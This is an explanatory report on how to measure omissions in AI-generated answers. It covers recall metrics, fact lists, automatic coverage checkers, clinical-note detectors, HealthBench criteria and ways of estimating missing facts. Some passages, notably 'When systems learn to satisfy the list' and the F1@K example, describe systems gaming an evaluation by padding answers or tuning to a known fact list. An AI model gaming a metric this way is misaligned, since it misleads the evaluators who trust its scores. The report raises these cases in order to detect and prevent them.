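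By this rule, the paracetamol answer covers the 4 g daily maximum without stating it, because it allows no more than four doses of 1 g in 24 hours. It states the four-hour gap outright. The other three facts on the list are missing, because a plain "yes" is consistent with them but gives the reader no reason to believe them.

### Precision, recall and F1

The table shows the four usual scores and their values for the paracetamol answer. In the weighted score, the daily maximum and the warning about cold remedies each have a weight of 2, and the other three facts each have a weight of 1.

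| Score | Formula | Paracetamol answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision (P) | true statements ÷ all statements in the answer | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Factual recall (R) | listed facts stated ÷ all listed facts | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 |
| Severity-weighted recall | weight of the listed facts stated ÷ weight of all listed facts | 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 |
| F1 | 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R) | 0.8 ÷ 1.4 = 0.57 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is closer to the lower of the two. An answer with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4 gets an F1 of 0.57, while a plain average would be 0.7. But an answer with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1 also gets 0.57, so F1 can't distinguish an answer that is true but incomplete from one that is complete but mostly false. An evaluator looking for omissions should therefore report recall separately.

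Giving important facts more weight doesn't always lower the score of an answer that omits one. The weighted score here is slightly higher than the unweighted one because the answer states one of the two double-weighted facts. An answer that stated everything except the warning about cold remedies would have a weighted recall of 5/7, or 0.71, which is fairly high for an answer that lacks the most urgent fact. An evaluator can prevent this by marking some facts as critical and failing any answer that omits one, whatever its score.

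Someone also has to choose the weights. Jafari and colleagues have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 on both its relevance to the question and its importance relative to the other facts. They rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and add them, so a fact with the lowest rating on both has no weight. Using a model saves time, but Fox and colleagues found that two advanced models barely agreed about importance until they had a written rubric.

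Recall also depends on how finely the list divides the facts. The fourth item on the paracetamol list covers low body weight, liver and kidney conditions, and heavy drinking. Splitting it into three items would bring the list to seven and lower the same answer's recall from 0.4 to 0.29. Two recall scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same list.

Jafari and colleagues used their scores to compare six models on three sets of questions. They conclude that models do substantially better on precision than recall, but on one of the three sets, half the models had higher recall than precision. Their precision scores were also very low, at 6 to 39 percent. Any statement that the retrieved documents didn't support counted against the answer, even if it was true. They also found that models cover the few most important facts more reliably than the full set. This finding is more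 relevant to omissions, because it suggests that a low recall score overstates the harm.

### Earlier ways of counting facts

Graders were using fact lists almost twenty years before ChatGPT appeared. According to *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests for search systems, introduced them for question answering in 2003 and called the essential facts "nuggets". In 2004, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published the Pyramid method, a similar approach for summaries. Several people summarized the same material, and a fact counted for more if more of them included it, so the weights reflected the judgment of several writers rather than one grader's opinion.

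When language models began to write long answers, the best-known metrics stopped using a list of required facts. FActScore, from 2023, splits a biography into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia, so it measures only precision. In 2024, Wei and colleagues added a kind of recall that still doesn't need a list. Their score, F1@K, divides the number of supported facts in an answer, *S*, by a target number, *K*, and caps the result at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and precision.

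An answer can reach the target by including trivia. Suppose *K* is 5, and someone adds three true statements to the paracetamol answer: Americans call the drug acetaminophen, it comes as tablets and syrup, and shops sell it without a prescription.

| Answer | Supported facts | F1@5 | Recall on the list | F1 on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.57 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Original plus three trivial facts | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
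| All five required facts | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The padded answer gets the same full marks on F1@5 as the complete one, although the person with a cold still hasn't learned anything about cold remedies. Dejl and colleagues point out that the score also doesn't show which facts are missing, so nobody can use it to repair the answer. Choosing *K* is another problem. Wei and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in answers from a group of models, but Jafari and colleagues object that the behaviour of models can't show how many facts a good answer needs.

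### Checking automatically whether an answer contains a fact

A person can check one answer against five facts in a minute or two, but checking hundreds of answers takes hours, so researchers have automated the comparison. This is difficult mainly because an answer can express the same fact in many ways.

#### Three methods that start from background texts

Dejl and colleagues tested three methods that don't need a finished list of required facts. Each method takes the question, the answer and a set of background texts, and sorts the relevant facts in those texts into those the answer covers and those it misses. The score is the fraction of these facts that the answer covers.

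The entailment method first splits the answer and the texts into single statements. A model rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone, then discards statements from the texts that have little to do with the question. It then compares the remaining statements in pairs to see whether one entails the other, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. A statement from the texts counts as covered if a statement in the answer entails it, directly or through a chain of other statements.

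The method takes a lot of computing. With 10 statements in the answer and 50 in the texts, it needs 3,450 comparisons. But it can produce the smallest set of statements that would complete the answer. If one missing fact entails another, the answer needs only the more specific one.

In the question-and-answer method, a model writes questions that the material addresses, such as "Which other products contain paracetamol?" It answers each question using the chatbot's answer, then using each background text, and compares the results. The leaflet would give "many cold remedies" and the chatbot's answer would give nothing, so the method would report a missing fact. This method needs fewer comparisons because it only compares answers to the same question.

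The end-to-end method gives the model the question, the answer and the texts in a single prompt, and the model directly lists which facts the answer covers and which it misses.

Dejl and colleagues tested the methods with five models on two collections of contradictory texts. They knew which texts each answer reflected, so they could check whether a method's score was consistent with what the answer should have received. The best end-to-end version was consistent 85 percent of the time and the best question-and-answer version 81 percent. The entailment method did worse than both with every model, probably because it judges each pair of statements out of context. When the researchers checked results by hand, the end-to-end method again did best and the entailment method did worst; its lists were fully correct only 48 percent of the time.

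The end-to-end method succeeded even though model judges did badly when asked whether a clinical note was complete. One reason may be that its prompt requires the model to list facts rather than give a general verdict. The missing material was also often one side of a contradiction, which is probably easier to notice than a single missing allergy.

The end-to-end method also depends more on which model runs it. Its average result varied about five times as much across the five models as the question-and-answer method's. With long texts, it sometimes failed to match statements in the answer and the source that had the same meaning but different wording. An evaluator with short sources and a strong model can reasonably start with the end-to-end method, but should check a sample of its lists by hand.

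All three methods treat the background texts as true and complete. If a text contains a false claim, an answer loses marks for leaving it out.

#### Matching facts in three stages

When a list of required facts already exists, the evaluator only has to match it against the answer. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) divides this matching into three stages.

1. **Fact extraction.** A program splits the answer into facts about as detailed as those on the list, and replaces words such as "he" with the name they refer to.
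2. **Candidate selection.** For each listed fact, the program looks for statements in the answer with similar wording. If none of them proves to be a match, it looks for statements with a similar meaning.
3. **Entailment checking.** A model decides whether a candidate, or several candidates together, really entails the listed fact.

The middle stage is needed because a listed fact can be spread over several statements, and an answer with 20 statements has more than a million possible combinations, too many to check. The last stage is needed because similar sentences can differ in meaning. "Check the label of anything else you take" resembles the warning about cold remedies, but a reader could follow it without knowing that acetaminophen and paracetamol are the same drug.

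Simple word matching can miss facts that an answer includes and credit it with facts that it leaves out. Ardestani and colleagues give the example of a question about which directors influenced European cinema. Word matching misses Federico Fellini because the answer calls him "Il Maestro", and wrongly counts Ingmar Bergman because the answer mentions Bergman's son. On three sets of questions, they report that their own method scored recall substantially more accurately than word matching or a single long prompt.

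#### Changing the source instead of reading the answer

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test whether a summary omits a fact by altering that fact in the source report and measuring how the summary's probability changes. Suppose a report states that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. They change this to "nearly two thirds" and leave the rest of the report and its summary alone. A language model then calculates how probable the summary is given each version of the report. A summary that includes the original figure should become less probable after the change, while one that omits it should be little affected.

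The researchers tried this on 80 pairs of summaries, one that stated a fact and one that didn't. They measured the chance that a summary lacking the fact would get a higher omission score than one containing it, so random guessing would score 0.5. With several alterations per fact, four open models scored between 0.76 and 0.83. The best method that only read the text scored 0.64.

Part of that result comes from wording rather than meaning. Rephrasing the source without changing the fact also made the summaries less probable, and when the researchers subtracted this effect, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which an evaluator outside a company often can't get.

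The rival methods gave weak results. One of them, a small-scale adaptation of the closed-question approach from Jafari and colleagues, reached only 0.62. The missing facts were things like reasons, qualifications and quantities, and the judges were small open models, so stronger ones may do much better. But a judge can still answer a closed question incorrectly, so an evaluator has to test it on answers where the right verdict is known.

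COVERAGE-TRACE, like the matching methods, can only check a fact that somebody has already chosen. A later section covers how to choose the facts.

### Answers that are faithful to their sources but incomplete

Two scores are specific to systems that retrieve documents. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. Context recall measures how well the search worked, as the share of the required facts that the retrieved passages contain.

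Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot retrieves three passages about paracetamol doses and gives the two-statement answer. The passages support both statements, so faithfulness is 1. If the passages contain only two of the five required facts, the daily maximum and the four-hour gap, context recall is 0.4, and so is the answer's factual recall. The answer includes every required fact the search found but omits the other three.

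If the search also finds the passage on cold remedies but the chatbot gives the same answer, faithfulness stays at 1 and factual recall at 0.4, while context recall rises to 0.6. The gap between 0.6 and 0.4 shows that the model had a required fact and didn't use it. An evaluator who saw only the faithfulness score would not know that either answer had a problem, or which part of the system to fix.

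Faithfulness also differs from precision. An answer can be completely faithful to an outdated leaflet and still be wrong, or it can state something true that no retrieved passage mentions.

Some tools estimate completeness without a list of required facts. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) has a model derive the aspects of a topic from the question alone, then calculates the share of those aspects that the retrieved passages support and the share that the answer addresses. This works when the question names everything the reader needs to know. For the question about paracetamol, a model might derive "how much" and "how often" but not "what else contains it". The incomplete answer would then get full marks for completeness.

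RAGVUE scores completeness separately from clarity. In a test on 100 artificial examples, answers averaged 0.70 for clarity and 0.12 for completeness. These averages show that an answer can read well and cover very little of the question. They can't be used to judge real systems, because most of the answers were deliberately flawed.

### Two detectors for clinical notes

Fox and colleagues provide the best evidence that closed questions help. They tried such questions on the clinical notes with planted omissions, where ordinary judges had done little better than chance. The researchers' new detector has four steps.

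1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. This produced about 39 facts per note.
2. An audit removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, and grades the severity of the rest.
3. A judge decides whether the note states each fact, and a further check looks again for those it couldn't find.
4. The detector flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

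The other detector is the evolved prompt from GEPA's searches that improved once the judge could reason. It does the listing and checking in a single call. It gave nearly all complete notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged every note with a lower score.

| | Per-fact pipeline | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
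| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered facts | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Both detectors miss most of the omissions, but their flags are worth following up. In the earlier example of 1,000 notes, 200 of which have an omission, the pipeline would flag about 49 incomplete notes and 22 complete ones. The evolved prompt would flag about 74 incomplete notes and 50 complete ones. So about 70 percent of the pipeline's flags and 60 percent of the prompt's would be correct, compared with 24 percent for the ordinary yes/no judge.

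The choice between the prompt and the pipeline depends on who reads the flags. The prompt finds more omissions at about a tenth of the cost, but someone then has to reread the whole note. The pipeline can flag a specific omission, such as an unrecorded allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, which a person can check in seconds. It is poor at spotting invented statements, because adding a false sentence doesn't remove any of the facts it looks for, so those need a separate check.

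#### Why one verdict per fact matters

Fox and colleagues also gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked it for a single score. Its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list raised it to 0.79. They estimate that the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. A judge given the list and allowed to reason reached only 0.70, so more room to work might explain some of the benefit of separate verdicts, but probably not all of it.

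Averaging the verdicts loses much of this information. One missing fact among 38 lowers a note's recall by less than three percentage points. Notes with an omission averaged 92.9 percent recall, and clean notes averaged only 95.3 percent because a few facts seem to be missing from almost any note. When the researchers flagged notes with low average recall, they caught 7.6 percent of the omissions. When they used the same verdicts to flag notes that lacked a critical fact, they caught 20.6 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

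The rule works only if the list is selective. The researchers also tried a cruder method that checked about 62 unaudited facts per consultation and flagged any note that missed one. It flagged 98.7 percent of the clean notes.

#### Facts that appear elsewhere in the note

Neither detector worked on the 57 test notes that still contained the removed fact in full elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the evolved prompt flagged four, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate.

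These may not be real failures, since the note still states the fact, but where the fact appears can matter. A note might describe a normal examination and then cite an abnormal finding as the reason for the diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the examination section would miss that finding.

Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, though they haven't tested this. People usually read a chatbot's answer from start to finish, so one clear mention of a fact is normally enough.

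#### How far the results reach

The pipeline could have an unfair advantage because Fox and colleagues built the test with a similar procedure, which also starts by listing facts from the transcript. The researchers respond that their cruder method, with its own prompts and list, ranked clean and flawed notes about as well as the pipeline did. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician co-wrote the paper, and ten notes is a small sample.

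The severity grades are less reliable. When the same physician reviewed ten facts that had triggered a flag, they initially rated only one as critical, then six after seeing more context. They considered all ten clinically important, so the flags were still worth reading, but the model had a lower threshold for "critical" than the physician did.

The detectors also behaved differently on real notes from commercial AI scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7 percent of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4 percent of the notes in which an audit had found no failure. The evolved prompt flagged 85.1 percent and 44.2 percent. Some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed. When the researchers lowered the evolved prompt's threshold for real notes, it caught 32.2 percent of the incomplete ones with a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent. The best ordinary judge had caught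 slightly fewer, with almost twice the false-alarm rate, so the evolved prompt's advantage on real notes is mainly fewer false alarms.

An evaluator can't apply the published thresholds unchanged. They need to test the detector on a set of their own answers, some complete and some incomplete, to find out how often it is right.

### When systems learn to satisfy the list

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, raises a more general objection to automatic grading. Researchers approve a model judge after comparing its grades with people's grades on existing systems. Developers then build the same kind of judge into new systems, for example to choose which documents to use. Human graders agree that the new systems are often better. But the judge is now grading answers that a similar judge helped to produce, so a high score may only mean that the two judges agree, and the earlier comparison with people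 no longer shows that the judge is reliable.

Fact lists have the same weakness if developers know what is on them. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Insider Knowledge* that a system can reach near-perfect scores of 0.97 to 0.99 when its developers know the evaluator's fact list and prompts.

Dietz responds by proposing to keep model judges but renew the human part of the evaluation in every development cycle. People grade answers from the current systems and write new fact lists, and researchers check the judge against those grades and lists. The lists should contain facts that a model can't guess from the question alone, though Dietz acknowledges that such lists are getting harder to write.

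That last requirement is too strict for omissions. If a chatbot guesses that an answer about paracetamol needs a warning about cold remedies, and includes it, the person with a cold is better off. The evaluator wants to catch a system that has learned the warning for this one question and nothing more general. A new question can reveal this, such as whether someone taking ibuprofen for a headache can also take a cold remedy, since some cold remedies contain ibuprofen.

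A system could also raise its recall by adding every warning it can generate. The warnings might all be true, so precision wouldn't fall, but a reader could miss the important one. Evaluators should therefore compare the lengths of answers as well as their recall. They should also keep the list and some of the questions private, and replace them regularly. Someone then has to keep writing new lists, which is hardest for an evaluator who doesn't know the field.

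## Building the list without knowing the field

An evaluator who can write a complete list of required facts from memory hardly needs the list. Evaluators outside the field have to get the facts from other sources, which differ in how much effort they take to use and which facts they leave out.

| Source | Main cost | What the list is likely to lack |
|---|---|---|
| An authoritative document | The evaluator's reading time | Facts specific to the asker, or newer than the document |
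| Specialists | Several hours of paid work per question | Facts that one particular specialist didn't think of |
| Answers from several models | Time to verify each fact | Facts that none of the models mentions |
| Model critiques of an answer | Time to check each complaint | Facts that the critic doesn't know |

### Taking facts from an authoritative document

The easiest method is to find the document that a specialist would consult. For the paracetamol question, the evaluator reads the NHS page and writes down every statement that could change what an adult with a cold does. It's best to do this before seeing any answer, because a fluent one could narrow the evaluator's thinking, much as the shortened fault trees did.

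Baziotis's *Criteria-Eval* describes how Samaya, which makes a question-answering system for financial analysts, writes its lists. Finance professionals write them, but an outsider can follow the same steps.

1. Set a date for the question, and use only information that was public by then.
2. Fix the scope, such as the period and the companies to compare.
3. Research the question in authoritative sources, such as company filings and transcripts of earnings calls. Samaya bans AI tools at this stage, including its own.
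4. Write each fact as a full sentence that a grader can mark as met or not met, and record its source.

The sentence also has to keep any condition attached to the fact. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four people check 451 facts that a program had extracted from model answers. About 13 percent were incomplete, and half of those lacked a condition. In another set, which the researchers chose because it had many such problems, restoring the missing context changed 25 percent of the verdicts on whether a fact was true. "The daily maximum is 4 g" lacks a condition, because it holds for most adults but not for everyone.

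A model can do the extraction, but it tends to include too much. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in consultation transcripts. Even without the background details, its lists averaged 25 to 33 facts, depending on the collection, compared with 24 for lists written by people.

Those transcripts were an unusually good source because a note only has to record what happened in the consultation. A guideline or statute doesn't contain everything an asker needs. For example, someone who worked only from the text of the securities rule in the *Macquarie* case would miss the court's later ruling on which omissions the rule covers, and an outsider may not know that such a ruling exists.

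Paying other outsiders to do the reading doesn't solve this. Elicit's *Trust at scale*, the company's account of testing its research tool for scientific papers, says that contractors were cheaper and faster than experts but generally lacked specialist knowledge. Instructions for them were also hard to write.

### Paying specialists to write criteria

Specialists' time is better spent writing criteria than grading answers, because a criterion can be reused for every answer to the same question, including answers from future models. Writing criteria also doesn't require specialists to spot what an answer leaves out, which experts often do badly. The physicians who reviewed planted errors missed most of the omissions.

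#### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI built its 2025 test HealthBench this way. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation and adds or subtracts points if the answer meets it. GPT-4.1 did the grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

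HealthBench adds up the points without requiring a minimum, so an answer can make up for a missing warning by doing well on other criteria. An evaluator looking for omissions can still use the criteria and ignore the total.

The total has also become less informative about current models. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran eight of them on HealthBench and dropped the test because their scores were too close together. It kept HealthBench Professional, a successor in which clinicians ask the questions and physicians have written criteria for each of the 525 cases.

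Vellum, a software company, relays launch scores for the newer test of 63.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values on 22 September 2026, so Astra's score here may be out of date.

A model can score high on HealthBench Professional and still give incomplete answers. *InclusionMed* breaks down the results of ten leading models by medical specialty and by what each criterion tests. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in all six named specialties but came eighth on criteria about completeness, with a weighted pass rate of 74 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, at 84 percent. The specialty scores are adjusted for length and the completeness rates aren't, so Astra's rankings may differ only because it writes shorter answers. Either way, someone choosing a model for completeness needs the results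 for those criteria as well as the overall score.

The ten models did worst on criteria about gathering information, with a median pass rate of 66 percent. Specialists know when an answer should begin with a question, such as whether the person has a liver condition. A list taken from a document could easily lack a criterion requiring that question, because guidelines mostly contain facts.

#### How many hours it takes

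Samaya reports that its experts spent more than 8,000 hours on 3,000 questions, or a little under three hours per question, and that most lists have around 20 criteria. Some questions have lists from several experts, so the average time per list is shorter.

Zheng and colleagues report a much higher cost for their Chinese medical test, which has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Physicians spent 8 to 16 hours on each case, and others spent 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. Those hours include writing the case, which an evaluator who already has questions can skip. They put the total cost at around RMB 1.6 million, or only about RMB 40 to 46 (roughly six US dollars) for each hour they report. That rate is a poor guide to what physicians would charge elsewhere.

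An evaluator with a small budget can draft the lists from documents and pay a specialist to correct only those where an omission could do the most harm. If even that is too expensive, the evaluator can use published criteria. Zheng and colleagues list 73 general criteria that their physicians used as a reference. One is whether self-care advice says when to stop and get help. Someone who knows nothing about paracetamol could apply that criterion to the cold question, look up when a person taking the drug needs medical advice, and find the warning about overdose.

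An outsider who writes only general criteria, with no facts specific to the case, will still miss many of the omissions. The 11 models in that study met 60 percent of the criteria that recur across cases, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 39 percent of those on the clinical content of a particular case.

#### Why specialists' lists differ

Samaya measured how far two experts' lists for the same question overlap by writing an answer that met every criterion on one list and grading it against the other. On average, the answer met about 29 percent of the second list's criteria. Baziotis says that experts usually agree on the core facts, such as a headline revenue figure, and differ on many minor ones. Samaya deliberately asks for the minor facts so that its systems can't easily reach a perfect score.

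Similarly, when other physicians wrote answers to 285 of the Chinese test's cases, their answers met an average of 10 of the 30 criteria. Most of these physicians were residents, who are still training, but a gap this large suggests that many of the criteria go beyond what a working doctor would normally say.

An exhaustive list is useful for ranking strong systems, but it produces too many false alarms when used to find material omissions, because nearly every answer lacks something on the list. The evaluator should therefore ask the specialist which facts would change what the reader does, rather than what a perfect answer would contain.

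### Pooling facts from several models

Models can supply candidate facts much more cheaply than specialists can. Liu and colleagues used models this way to build FactRBench, a test that measures factual recall as well as precision. They collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1-405B to 649 questions that people had put to chatbots. A program split the answers into separate facts, searched Google for evidence on each one, and kept those that the evidence supported. The combined lists averaged about 71 facts per question.

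The researchers first removed questions with too many acceptable answers, such as one asking for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because no list of required facts could be complete for them.

For another 447 questions, they took the reference facts from popular answers on Reddit forums about science, history, engineering and economics. GPT-4o's recall was 77 percent on the pooled lists and 17 percent on the lists from Reddit.

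Part of the difference arises because the pool included GPT-4o's own facts. But eight other models, which had contributed nothing to the pool, also scored between 52 and 67 percent on the pooled lists and only 13 to 17 percent on the Reddit ones. The best of these, Mistral-123B, scored 67.3 percent on the pooled lists, only slightly below the 68.4 percent scored by Llama 3.1-405B, which had contributed to them. Answers from different companies' models evidently contain many of the same facts.

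The two sets had different questions, and forum answers may contain more side remarks that no one would require. Even so, the results suggest that a pooled list mostly measures how closely an answer resembles other models' answers. If all the models leave out a warning, the list will lack it too, and an answer without it can still get full marks. Liu and colleagues warn that gaps in the lists could make recall scores too low, which happens if an answer contains facts that the list lacks. But scores will be too high where the models share a gap.

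Verification removes false statements from the pool but doesn't show which of the rest are important. An outsider with 71 true statements about a medicine still has to choose the few that matter. Specialists can make that choice by rating the pooled statements, as physicians did for NOHARM, so they don't have to write the whole list themselves.

### Using critiques to find missing facts

Another approach is to have a model critique an answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 by giving people summaries along with model-written critiques, which pointed out inaccuracies and important missing information. People found about 50 percent more flaws with the critiques than they did unaided.

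That result is encouraging, but it comes from much older models and a relatively simple task. People could check the summarized texts for themselves. Recchia and colleagues point out that in harder fields, finding a flaw takes deep expertise and there are many more ways to be wrong.

Other researchers have studied ways to help people who know less than the model does. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. More recent experiments use debate, in which two models argue for different answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. Debate has helped judges choose the correct answer, mostly in tests about stories they couldn't read in full.

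These results may not carry over to omissions, because a debater has to come up with a missing fact before raising it. Recchia and colleagues also note that researchers have mostly measured whether the judge reached the right verdict, and much less often whether the judge found the real problem. An evaluator building a list needs to find the real problem. One who rejects the paracetamol answer for not mentioning drowsiness has reached the right verdict but still hasn't learned about cold remedies.

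The model judges DeLucia and colleagues tested often had this problem, and they also required details that clinicians considered optional. An outsider reading such a critique would have trouble telling which facts were necessary.

Critiques are therefore more useful as suggestions than as verdicts. The evaluator can collect a few practice answers, ask several models what each answer leaves out, and check every suggestion against an authoritative source. If a suggestion is true and would change what the reader does, it goes on the list. The list has to be finished before the real grading starts, or it will include omissions found in one system's answers that nobody looked for in the others'.

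### Estimating what is still missing

An evaluator who has two independently made lists can estimate how many facts both lists miss. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. They then catch a second batch, and the share of it that is marked estimates the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time.

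Suppose one person lists 12 facts, another lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second person found 8 of the first person's 12 facts, or two thirds. If they also found two thirds of all the facts there are, their 10 facts imply a total of 15. In general, if *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of facts they share, the estimated total *N* is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15.

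The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different facts, so about one is still missing.

With lists this short, a single decision about wording can change the result. If the evaluator decides that one of the eight matches is two different facts, the estimate rises to 17, the combined list to 15, and the number missing to two. With nine matches, the estimate is 13.3 and the combined list has 13 facts, so hardly anything seems to be missing. The formula gives no answer if the lists share no facts.

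#### When the estimate is too low

The calculation assumes that finding a fact on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. Lists by two similar models break this assumption. For example, a question might have 20 material facts, of which 15 are widely available online and 5 appear only in a specialist guideline that neither model draws on. If the models find 12 and 10 of the 15 familiar facts and share 8, the formula again gives 15. This correctly estimates how many facts the two models might mention, but leaves out the 5 in the guideline.

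In one such case from the Chinese medical test, a patient on immunotherapy had suspected lung inflammation, a side effect of the treatment. All 11 models, from ten companies, left out the same diagnostic tests and steps for managing the side effect. Lists from two of these models could have overlapped almost completely and still lacked all of these items. The researchers had removed cases on which earlier models did well, so shared gaps are probably more common in this test than in everyday questions.

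Obvious facts also make the estimate too low, even when people write the lists. Almost everyone will list the daily maximum for paracetamol, while few may think of heavy drinking. The obvious facts increase the overlap, so both lists look nearly complete.

#### When the estimate is too high

The formula can instead overestimate how many facts are missing when the writers have different interests. A pharmacist might list mainly interactions with other medicines, and a liver specialist mainly warning signs of an overdose. Their lists would share little, so the formula would give a high estimate even if the two lists together were complete.

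Optional facts have a similar effect. If two of Samaya's experts each write 20 criteria and share 29 percent of them, or about six, the formula gives a total of 69. Their combined list would have 34, so about half the criteria would seem to be missing. Most of those are probably minor points that only some experts would include. The evaluator should remove immaterial facts from both lists before comparing them.

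The estimate is most useful when the lists have different origins, such as one from an official document and one from a specialist who hasn't just read it. A high estimate of missing facts is a good reason to keep looking. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because lists that omit the same facts can also produce it.

### Errors in the finished list

An expert's list can still have mistakes and gaps. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes and found all of them flawed as answer keys, with an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

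Besides leaving facts out, some notes recorded a doctor's tentative diagnosis as certain. In one consultation, the doctor said, "I think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded the contusion as definite. A grader who used that note as the answer key would mark down an answer for keeping the doctor's uncertainty.

Even after the researchers had repaired the notes, 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check.

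False entries in an answer key are easier to catch than missing ones. If several good answers contradict an entry, someone will probably check it. Elicit found mistakes in its manually verified "gold standard" answers in much this way, by reading detailed results. A missing entry causes no such conflict, because answers aren't marked down for leaving the fact out.

An evaluator can find some of the gaps in the list by looking for facts that appear in an answer but not on the list. If an answer mentions kidney conditions and the list doesn't, the evaluator can look up whether they matter and add them if they do. They then have to regrade all the earlier answers. This won't catch a fact that every answer leaves out, so a second list from another source is still useful.

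### Agreeing on which facts are critical

The list also has to say which facts are serious enough to fail an answer. People and models often disagree about this, and the usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people grade 100 facts, each marks 80 of them as critical, and they agree on 70. If each had picked 80 facts at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.06, barely better than chance. If they had agreed on 90 facts, kappa would be 0.69. A negative kappa means that two graders agree less often than they would by chance.

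In the study by Fox and colleagues, two models' severity grades had a kappa of 0.18 without a written rubric. Two models given a rubric had a kappa of 0.66, though the models and other details also differed. The two models without a rubric were successive versions from the same family, so one might have expected them to agree more.

The rubric also worked reasonably well when people applied it. A clinician not involved in the study used it to grade 12 findings from the commercial scribes' notes and matched the existing grade on nine. One of the paper's authors, a physician, regraded another 20. Together, the two clinicians matched 25 of the 32 existing grades and were never off by more than one step. A one-step difference can still decide whether a missing fact counts as critical and fails the note.

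An outsider can write a rule for the paracetamol list, such as "a fact is critical if someone who follows the answer without it could come to serious harm". Two people should apply the rule separately and compare their grades. They will probably agree on cold remedies and disagree about the item on body weight, liver and kidney conditions, and drinking, because it could be vital for one asker and irrelevant to another. The outsider therefore also has to state in the rule whether a fact counts as critical when it matters to only a few readers.

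## When a metric stops varying or suddenly falls

A score is useful only while it responds to the quality of the answers. When it stops doing so, people sometimes call this "metric collapse", but the term has no settled meaning, and each problem it describes needs its own test. *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) uses "collapse" both for scores that bunch near the top of the scale and for scores that drop by half. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses it when supposedly separate criteria give nearly the same result.

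| Kind | What the evaluator sees | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | All systems score about the same, usually near the maximum | Compare the spread between systems with the spread between repeated runs |
| Merged criteria | Accuracy, completeness and clarity rise and fall together | Inspect the correlations between them |
| Sudden fall | One score drops sharply | Split the drop by question type and by stage of the pipeline |

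These tests describe the pattern but often don't identify its cause. Flat scores, for example, could mean that the systems are equally good or that the metric can't detect the differences between them.

### Saturation

To decide whether two scores really differ, an evaluator needs to know how much a score changes when nothing else does. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count things in images, measured this before comparing any models. The researchers ran every model three times under each condition and calculated the standard deviation, σ, of the repeated scores. Two single runs count as different only if the gap between them is larger than

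1.96 × σ × √2.

The formula includes √2 because both runs vary, and 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent confidence. With a pooled σ of 0.70 percentage points, the smallest meaningful gap was 1.93 points. By the same formula, two runs of the steadiest model could differ by about half a point by chance, and two runs of the noisiest by almost seven.

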